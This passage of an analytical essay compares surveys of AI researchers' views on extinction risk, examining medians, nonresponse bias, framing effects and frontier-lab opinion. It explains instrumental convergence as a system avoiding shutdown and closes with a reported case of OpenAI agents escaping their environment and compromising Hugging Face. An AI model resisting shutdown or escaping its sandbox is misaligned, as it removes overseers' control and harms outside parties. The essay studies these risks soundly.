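In October 2023 the team wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, everyone who had published at the six venues in the past year and whose contact details it could find. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50. After an advance notice and many reminders, 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question and 14% reached the end of the survey.

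Respondents answered two questions that covered extinction. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they directly estimated the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Each respondent got one of three versions of this second question at random. The table combines results from AI Impacts and from Grace and colleagues.

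| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from any AI cause, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

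Oddly, the median answer to the narrower question in the third row was twice the median for extinction from AI in general. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to picture.

The doubling reflects only a small change in the answers, though. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other as soon as half the answers reach 10%. The share at or above 10% rose from 47% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

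For the same reason, the median can stay the same while opinions change. The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Both fell even though respondents' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

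### Why the mean is three times the median

The median answer to the general extinction question was 5%. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also cites, was 16.2%. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, but the median is the middle answer, so it doesn't depend on how high the highest answers are.

Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%. The two highest answers make up almost three quarters of the total. If the highest answer changed from 80% to 99%, the mean would rise by nearly two percentage points and the median would stay at 5%.

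The ESPAI figures also allow a rough estimate of how high the high answers were. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, about 47% gave 10% or more, and the remaining 3% or so fell in between. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the average answer in the upper group must lie between

(16.2 − 0.50 × 5 − 0.03 × 10) / 0.47 ≈ 28.5%

and

16.2 / 0.47 ≈ 34.5%

The lower limit assumes that everyone else answered as high as they could, and the upper limit that they all answered zero. So nearly half of these researchers gave probabilities that average about 30%, while the other half gave 5% or less. A headline of "5%" leaves out the first group, and a headline of "16%" is close to very few researchers' answers.

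The mean also depends more than the median on the question's format. When respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, the mean for the extremely bad one was only 9%, although the median was still 5%. Seeing better outcomes on the same page probably discouraged very high answers.

High probabilities of disaster often came from people who were hopeful overall. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

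### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Several researchers objected to the survey when its results made headlines in January 2024. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their criticisms. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and pointed out that respondents had to assume in some questions that high-level machine intelligence will be built.

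One question tells respondents to assume that such machines will exist, but this assumption doesn't explain the large numbers. That question produced the lowest share of high answers, 38%, while the three direct questions, which don't include the assumption, produced between 41% and 51%. The formats also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the assumption's effect. Still, if the assumption had inflated the results, we would expect the question containing it to have produced a higher share than the others.

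Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. One version of the question did give a broad mechanism, human inability to control advanced AI, and the answers to it were slightly higher. A more detailed scenario might have drawn lower answers, because respondents could have looked for its weak points, but the results give no sign that vagueness raised the numbers.

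A better version of Dietterich's complaint is that asking for the probability of extinction itself brings up the idea. A respondent who had never thought about it must then choose a number, and 0% may seem overconfident. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team tests its questions by having people think aloud as they answer, and varies the wording to see whether the answers change. She adds that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned, even as an example.

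These precautions address leading language, but they can't remove the effect of raising the subject, since all four wordings raise it. That effect is probably the biggest reason the ESPAI and UCL survey results look so different. It isn't a flaw in either survey, because researchers have to mention an outcome to ask how likely people think it is.

### Who was willing to answer

A second criticism is about who runs the survey. AI Impacts has received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace told Scientific American that this criticism is "probably hard to head off", and pointed out that she has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction. She notes in the FAQ that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce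 nonresponse bias.

The funding matters less than it might because the questions are public and critics can check them for bias. It could still have affected who replied. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about extinction from AI. The logos made little difference to the response rate. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment, and similar response rates don't mean that the same kinds of people responded.

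According to Grace, 95% of all respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question. Some readers had also suspected that most respondents skipped it, because the count for each version is much smaller than 2,778, but the counts are small because the survey gave each version to a random part of the sample. Only about 5% of those who began the survey failed to reach the final page. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still be 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been the least worried.

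The 85% who never answered are a bigger problem. The median could be wrong even if the skew were modest. On the question about long-run outcomes, 58% gave an extremely bad one at least 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, their true share would be only 50%, and any stronger skew would push the median below 5%. The large minority at 10% or more is sturdier:

| If people who gave at least 10% were this much likelier to take part | True share, general extinction question | True share, extremely bad outcome |
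|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 47% | 38% |
| Twice as likely | 31% | 23% |
| Three times as likely | 23% | 17% |

Even if researchers who give extinction-level outcomes at least a 10% chance were overrepresented threefold in the survey, they would still make up about one in five researchers. Overrepresentation that large would be extraordinary for a survey whose invitation doesn't mention risk.

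Grace gives two more arguments against a strong skew. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI had little reason to seek out the survey, and their median answer was also 5%. Of those who opened the survey and looked at its questions, only about 15% left without answering any. If all of those who left had answered below 10%, the 47% would have dropped to about 40%.

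The first argument applies better to enthusiasts than to refusers. Dietterich had thought about the subject a great deal but did not take part because he disliked the questions. In 2024 the team added a link for people to explain why they were declining. Out of tens of thousands of people, twelve did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve replies are too few to estimate the number of refusers.

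Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues do not include the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might have quite different priorities. Those authors are presumably few compared with the thousands who publish at the large conferences. She also suspected that junior people would be more likely to reply because they get less email, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

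AI Impacts has in turn criticised the UCL survey. In its FAQ, it calls the UCL methods worse "in most relevant ways" and compares the UCL survey's 4% response rate with its own 15%. But the 15% includes everyone who answered anything, while the 4% includes only the people whose answers the UCL team kept. It is fairer to compare the share who finished, which was 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the UCL survey. ESPAI's rate is still much higher, and its payments, reminders and checks on nonrespondents are real advantages. AI Impacts also objected that the UCL team had chosen its own survey population and had not been transparent about it. The UCL team has since answered this by publishing a paper that describes a random draw from a list of arXiv authors.

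### Forecasts nobody can make

Even with a perfect sample, respondents would be guessing about something that has never happened. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubts most of them are doing a careful risk analysis, and respondents weren't asked to justify their numbers. The UCL team avoided probabilities for similar reasons, and Karanam writes that the answers it collected are valuable for what they show about how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

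ESPAI's own results are good evidence for this criticism. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of oversampling people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

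Estimates also depend on who is forecasting. In a 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues and summarised by Grace and colleagues, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction on other questions, gave 0.38%. The tournament used a narrower definition than ESPAI and had only 59 experts across AI, nuclear and biological risk, so its 3% isn't a correction of ESPAI's 5%. The eightfold gap between the two groups suggests that neither number should be treated as very precise.

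Karger and colleagues also found that the answer format could greatly affect estimates. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then gave its probabilities in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. If people with little practice in probabilities write "5%" to mean "very unlikely", ESPAI's median is weaker evidence of how likely researchers think extinction is than it seems.

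Grace doubts that this happened. Someone who means one in a million and wants to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. The many answers of 10% and above would also be hard to explain, since few people write 50% for something they consider almost impossible. Her argument is persuasive against the idea that the whole distribution is an illusion, but it is weaker for the middle range, where an answer of 5% might easily have been 2% or 8% on another day.

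She also makes a more general defence. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, which would be reassuring if true. The survey refutes this, even if its respondents are poor forecasters. Her argument seems right to me only for the claim about opinion, which the survey was built to test.

Her second defence is that policy has to rest on guesses about the future, so the guesses of many well-informed people are better than one official's unstated hunch. That may be true, but it doesn't show that researchers guess better than people with a record of forecasting.

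### Ratings and lists

On closed questions, existential risk falls somewhere between the two extremes. When ESPAI respondents rated eleven scenarios, more than 70% said that "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and for AI making inequality worse. Two scenarios came close to what people usually mean by existential risk from AI. In one, a powerful system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals gain great power, and people have less say in decisions. These two scenarios ranked seventh and tenth by share of "extreme" ratings.

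These same respondents' median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was at least 5%. Misinformation came well ahead of machines with the wrong goals in their ratings, as it did in the UCL answers. Much of the apparent conflict between the two surveys therefore also exists within ESPAI.

Another ESPAI question shows that researchers can consider a danger serious without putting it first. Respondents read a summary of computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable system will carry out people's literal requests even when they really want something else. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

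Earlier surveys asked different questions and got widely different results. Grace and colleagues describe a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of authors from two of the leading conferences. It drew 524 respondents from 2,652 invitations and used almost the same five outcomes as ESPAI, but the median probability for the extremely bad outcome was 2%. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 authors in computational linguistics whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. That share doesn't measure how many expect extinction, because respondents only had to find such a catastrophe plausible, and a nuclear war would not necessarily end humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that 78% of AI experts agreed with an even broader statement, that technical researchers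 should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the closest thing to a list-based version of the UCL question. It reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the members see one another's answers and reasons, without names, and can then change their minds. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings and let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries and went through three rounds between September and November 2025.

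All the experts could choose the three risks, from a list of 24, that most concerned them over the next five years.

| Risk | Chose it among their three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

AI misalignment, the category for systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones, was not among the five most popular choices, so at most 21.6% could have picked it. Some people with the same worry probably chose "dangerous capabilities", which covers deception and self-proliferation and includes harm from misaligned systems.

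These shares seem much higher than the UCL ones mainly because each expert had three choices. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. The Delphi choices add up to about 300% and the UCL codes to 137%. Scaled down to the UCL total, weapons and cyberattacks would get about 12%, close to the 10.6% for malicious use. Misalignment would get at most 10%. That could still be well above 3.4%, but the panelists work on AI's risks, many of them in policy or governance, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts.

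The panel also gave probabilities, which look alarming beside ESPAI's. On average, experts put the chance of misalignment causing catastrophic harm within five years at about 17% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 9% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. But "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, which would be terrible but far short of ending humanity. Experts also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most.

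The panel's top concerns didn't always match its severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth among the top concerns but only twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have been more salient, or that experts cared about things the severity scale didn't capture. Either explanation could also apply to the UCL answers.

### How both results can hold

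| Survey and date | Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL survey, June to July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | Name the one thing that most worries you | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2%, 47% gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | The same | Probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Median 5%, mean 9%, 38% gave at least 10% |
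| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two leading conferences | Probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Authors in computational linguistics | Is a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war plausible this century? | 36% agreed |
| Saeri and colleagues, September to November 2025 | Specialists in AI risk | Choose three of 24 risks | 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, at most 21.6% misalignment |

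If a hundred researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance and ranked it as their second-greatest worry, the median probability would be 5%, but nobody would name extinction as their main worry. Their main worries could be spread across fifty different subjects, and the UCL survey found nearly that many, without the group as a whole being more worried about any of those subjects than about extinction.

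That makes a 5% median easy to reconcile with 3.4%. The upper half of the ESPAI answers is harder to reconcile. If the UCL respondents had similar views, about 47% of them would give extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance, with an average of around 30%. Even if everyone who named existential risk came from this group, only about one in fourteen of its members named it. Counting all five neighbouring codes, with no overlap, raises that to one in four. It is strange that people who see a 30% chance of such an outcome would write about another worry, such as fake news.

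The gap may arise partly because the surveys reached different populations. The scientists from other fields on the UCL list may give extinction a much lower probability than people who publish at a leading machine-learning conference. The UCL question also asked about present worries, so respondents may have left out dangers they consider distant. Some people may not dwell on a danger they feel unable to influence.

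The high probabilities may also be less firmly held than they look. A researcher asked for the probability of extinction can write 20% in a few seconds without having held that belief before or acting on it afterwards. Her answer is sincere, but it is a weaker guide to what she will worry about later than a considered estimate would be. Asking the same people both questions, in random order, would show how much of the gap comes from these quick answers and how much from the difference in samples.

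Opinion may have changed since either survey. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). The two questions differ too much to show a trend, and researchers can want slower development without fearing extinction.

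## Which researchers name it and which are missing from the surveys

In the UCL survey, 5% of researchers who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "is inevitable" named existential risk, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Both groups are large, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. AGI is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but O'Donovan and colleagues let respondents decide what the term meant.

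The team tested whether answers to the open-ended question varied with gender, employer, belief in AGI, optimism about AI, and whether respondents put the public's doubts down to ignorance. It reports a gap on existential risk only between respondents who believe in AGI and those who don't. It gives no breakdown by age, seniority or research field, so we don't know whether people who build language models name existential risk more often than people who work on image recognition.

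### Belief in AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues label the 5% and the 1% "existential risk/alignment", which could mean one code or two. A weighted average helps to decide. In the whole sample, 51% called AGI inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. If *x* is the percentage of the undecided who named the worry, the share for everyone is

0.51 × 5 + 0.24 × 1 + 0.25 × *x* = 2.79 + 0.25*x*

If the label covers existential risk alone, the total is 3.4% and *x* has to be about 2.4%. That lies between 1% and 5%, where we would expect undecided people to be. If the label covered both codes and no answer had both, the total would be 7.4% and *x* would have to be 18%. People with no firm view on AGI would then name these dangers more than three times as often as people who are sure it is coming, which is hard to believe. If the two codes overlapped almost completely, or the label covered the alignment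 code alone, *x* would have to be nearly 5%. That is possible but slightly odd, so the figures probably describe existential risk alone.

On that reading, if all three groups were equally likely to answer the open-ended question, the roughly 126 people who named existential risk divide up as follows.

| View of AGI | Share of respondents | Named existential risk | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
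| Inevitable | 51% | 5% | 95 |
| Neither | 25% | 2.4% (calculated) | 22 |
| Not inevitable | 24% | 1% | 9 |
| All respondents | 100% | 3.4% | 126 |

About three quarters of those who named existential risk think AGI is inevitable. But 95% of all the respondents who think AGI is inevitable named something else. If every respondent had thought so and answered as that group did, the overall share naming existential risk would have risen only from 3.4% to 5%. So although researchers who think AGI is inevitable are more likely to name existential risk, disagreement about AGI doesn't explain why so few researchers name it.

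The word "inevitable" makes the question a rough measure of belief in AGI. A researcher who thinks AGI is possible and very dangerous but preventable should disagree with the statement, and a few of the nine people in the bottom group may hold that view. Someone who expects AGI in 200 years should agree, although she has little reason to worry about it now.

Researchers who call AGI inevitable are the group that most often names existential risk, but they are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They also named privacy more often (5% against 2%). Privacy has no obvious link to superintelligence, which suggests that belief in AGI partly reflects a broader sense that AI is powerful enough to do serious harm.

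Among researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable, 10% named hype as their worry, compared with 2% of those who do. These extra answers only slightly reduced the share left for other worries. If they displaced all other answers evenly, a worry that would have got 5% would still have got about 4.6%, so the fall to 1% must come mostly from a real difference in what the two groups fear.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is compatible with the 51% in the UCL survey, because AGI could come from a method that nobody has invented yet. If the two samples represented the same population, at least 27% of it would hold both opinions, since 51% and 76% add up to 127%.

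People who hold both views expect AGI but don't know when it will arrive or what methods will produce it, so it is unlikely to be their main worry. The UCL result probably depends more on whether researchers expect AGI soon, from methods they already use, than on whether they expect it at all, but the UCL team didn't ask about timing. In Field's survey, which did touch on timing, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing machine-learning methods could produce it.

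### Familiarity with the arguments

Field also asked how well AI experts know the arguments for existential risk. The survey went to 1,090 people by email. Most had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, but the list included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. Roughly 10%, or 111 people, replied. Two thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9%, or at most ten people, worked on AI safety.

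One idea Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue the same sub-goals whatever their final aims. A system built to run a factory can't run it after being switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is the standard reply to the objection that machines have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. A researcher who hasn't come across this argument may find the idea of a dangerous machine rather silly.

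Field's abstract gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably quite a few more. The alignment problem was better known, but a third of respondents still knew no more than its name.

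These figures measure whether respondents knew the terms, which is not quite the same as whether they understood the ideas. More than 40% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields, two technical terms from machine learning. And 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs", which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Only 37% knew more about instrumental convergence than the term, so at least one respondent in seven accepted something like the idea without really knowing its name.

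The 78% who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks are also less alarmed, as a group, than that figure suggests. In the same survey, 43% said that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently believe that researchers should take these risks seriously and that the risks are overstated, but that person is unlikely to name them as their main worry.

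Field found that people who knew the safety literature tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of everyone else. People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

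The few safety researchers could account for much of that correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry, and they knew the safety terms far better than either group. A small group that is extreme on both measures can create a correlation even when there is none among everyone else. Field doesn't report the correlation without them.

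ESPAI, which had a larger sample, found a similar pattern. Respondents who had thought a good deal about the social effects of very advanced AI gave an extinction-level outcome a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. Still, half of the first group gave 9% or less.

Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research more than they disagree with it. If so, reading about it should change their minds, and the survey included a small experiment to test this. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. The passage was an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast *Situational Awareness*, or a WIRED article that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards,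 but the change was not statistically significant. Respondents rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing.

The experiment is weak evidence against persuasion. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and they spent a few minutes on it. A test that small could only have detected a big, immediate change of mind. Researchers who come to fear extinction may do so over years of arguing with colleagues, which a survey can't reproduce with a single excerpt.

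Worry could also be the cause, leading people to seek out the arguments. This is surely true of some of Field's respondents, since people who apply for a fellowship in AI safety are usually concerned already and then spend months learning the vocabulary. But it can't be the full explanation, because some argument or event must have worried them in the first place. Most likely, a little exposure prompts some people to read more and become both better informed and more worried, while others lose interest after the first article and never learn the terms.

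Knowing the arguments well doesn't guarantee agreement either. Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president who declined to answer ESPAI, is familiar with the debate. Separating persuasion from self-selection would require questioning the same researchers several times, starting before they encountered the arguments, and none of these surveys did that.

Familiarity may still affect the UCL answers through ease of recall. Respondents asked for a worry will quickly think of what they have been reading about or working on, whether that is loss of control or racial bias in datasets. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't measure familiarity, so its effect on the 3.4% is unknown. A catastrophic worry can also look like an everyday one. In a free-text answer to Field about misconceptions, one respondent complained that people look for catastrophe in rogue AI and overlook "slow structural harms to society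 that accumulate", such as fake news. In the UCL survey, that person might well have written "fake news" and been counted under misinformation.

### Researchers at the frontier companies

Of the UCL respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% worked in industry or the public sector, and few companies train the most advanced models. Karanam's description of the respondents as "those closest to the technology and most influential in steering its development" therefore doesn't fit the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues are more careful, warning that researchers will become harder to reach as companies take over the field and grow more secretive.

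The same authors nevertheless argue that their results support an idea from the sociology of science, that "distance lends enchantment". On this view, people who work directly on a technology see its flaws and are less certain about its future than people further away. That may well be true of AI researchers compared with journalists or investors. But the survey can't show that it is true within the field, because the published results don't separate researchers who train frontier models from those who use small neural networks to predict crop yields.

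The UCL survey gives no sign that company staff are more afraid of AI than academics are. Company staff were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's industry respondents, who numbered fewer than 20, were also slightly more likely than the academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. The UCL team doesn't mention a difference between companies and universities on existential risk, which suggests it found none. If so, the true gap is probably no more than about one and a half percentage points, since a larger one would have shown up in a sample of this size.

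The few companies at the frontier may be different. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including seven current and four former employees of frontier AI companies and nine academics. The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research, which might design better and better successors until progress no longer needed people. According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

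The number is somewhat uncertain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the chart in the same study as showing that 14 of 25 interviewees ranked it a serious or primary risk. The study's abstract and main text also differ on how many expected companies to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. The abstract reports 17 of 25, while the main text reports half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The abstract may include milder or vaguer statements. Either way, a majority of the interviewees took the danger seriously.

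The 25 researchers were not a cross-section of the field, and Field and colleagues don't present them as one. The team found seven by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related topics, including self-improving models, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including people the team knew through an AI safety training programme. They also asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, which helped to bring in sceptics. The team invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted spent up to an hour talking about this one subject.

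Worry about automated research also differs from worry about extinction. In 18 interviews, people said that automated research would make other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models", one said. In 17, they feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind, and in six, that whoever automated research first would gain lasting power over everyone else. If they had answered the UCL question in those words, a coder could have put their answers under the speed of development or the concentration of power, so some of the most worried researchers might not have counted towards the 3.4%.

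The interviews are more useful for comparing academics with lab staff, because both groups answered the same questions in the same two months. Every interviewee at a frontier company had thought about recursive improvement and reported discussing it regularly at work, often with encouragement from the company's leaders. Most of them saw a clear path to automating AI research. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

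In these interviews, researchers closer to frontier models were therefore more certain of dramatic change, the opposite of what O'Donovan and colleagues would predict. One former lab researcher attributed this to seeing first-hand that objections "just turned out to be false". But people at the companies also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, so the difference may have existed before they changed jobs. Sceptics added that companies which depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. The sample of 11 lab researchers and nine academics is too small to show how much each factor contributes.

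Researchers at different workplaces could answer the UCL question differently even if they all agreed about the probability of disaster. Loss of control will be one of the first worries people think of at a company where managers raise it in meetings. It will come to mind less often at a university where mentioning it invites ridicule, and some people there who do think of it may write down a more respectable worry.

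### Signatures and an invited audience

In July 2026, a much larger group of company employees went public with a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by 29 July. It warns that AI progress could speed up so much that people can no longer understand or control the systems it produces. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher total within about a day of publication, and by mid-September the statement listed 1,386 names.

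This is strong evidence that concern about losing control of AI is widespread inside these companies, among people who understand the technology. But the number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees are concerned, because there is no count of those who saw the statement and chose not to sign. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, thought it too weak, or been away. Some junior staff may also have felt that signing would help their careers, because the chief executive's name was near the top.

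The signatories expressed different worries. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", which would almost certainly count as existential risk. Dawn Song of Meta wrote about AI agents that find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Laura Weidinger of Google wrote about whether the technology will serve the public interest. If asked for their main worry, the three might well have given answers in different categories. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and its signatories ask for the means to slow down without asking anyone to do so yet. At least one signatory is a chief strategy officer rather than a researcher.

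People whose job is to reduce existential risk are among the most worried. In February 2026 the organisers of a Summit on Existential Security polled its attendees, whom they had invited as leaders and thinkers in that field. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a difference this large mostly reflects who was polled.

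The attendees' answers also show that people's estimates of a risk can be only loosely connected to the priority they give it. Asked where their community should put more effort, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, while on average the group leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI. They were judging which problem most needed extra resources, not which one frightens them most, and many may think misalignment already gets a good share. Still, if people who see a one-in-four chance of disaster don't automatically put rogue AI first, we shouldn't expect other researchers to.

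| Group | How people came to be included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UCL respondents, June to July 2024 | Random draw from authors on arXiv, about 4% of whom are in the analysis | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Field's respondents | Emails to conference authors, doctoral students, contacts and safety fellows, about 10% of whom replied | 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
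| Interviewees of Field and colleagues, August to September 2025 | Searches, workshops and personal networks, with 25 of 182 accepting | 14 or 20 of 25 saw automated AI research as a serious risk |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Invited as leaders on existential risk, with 59 sharing their answers | Median probability of 25% |
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Chose to sign | 1,171 asked for tools to control the pace of development |

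Only the UCL team started from a random sample, so its survey is the best of these for estimating how common a worry is among people who publish on AI, despite its low response rate. The others are better for learning how particular groups think, especially groups too small to show up in a survey of the whole field.

Even a very worried group of company employees would barely affect the UCL figure. Suppose that none of the 1,171 signatories was among the 165,226 authors on the UCL list, that the team added them all, and that every one of them named existential risk. If 3.4% of the original authors did so, the share for the enlarged list would be

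(0.034 × 165,226 + 1,171) / (165,226 + 1,171) ≈ 4.1%

The shortage of frontier employees therefore makes the 3.4% a bad guide to what the people building the most advanced systems think. For anyone who wants to know whether those people are frightened of their own work, this is the survey's most important limitation. It has little effect on the 3.4% as an estimate for AI researchers in general.

### What has changed since 2024

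UCL respondents answered in June and July 2024, two years before the statement from company employees, so a comparison of the two groups can't separate the effect of their jobs from the effect of the date. An academic who wrote "misinformation" in 2024 might have signed a similar statement in 2026 if asked.

Loss of control has since become less hypothetical. Field and colleagues wrote in their interview study, published in March 2026, that AI systems had not been able to improve themselves recursively. By August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work, according to the company's own estimate in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, an AI company, and that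 OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible".

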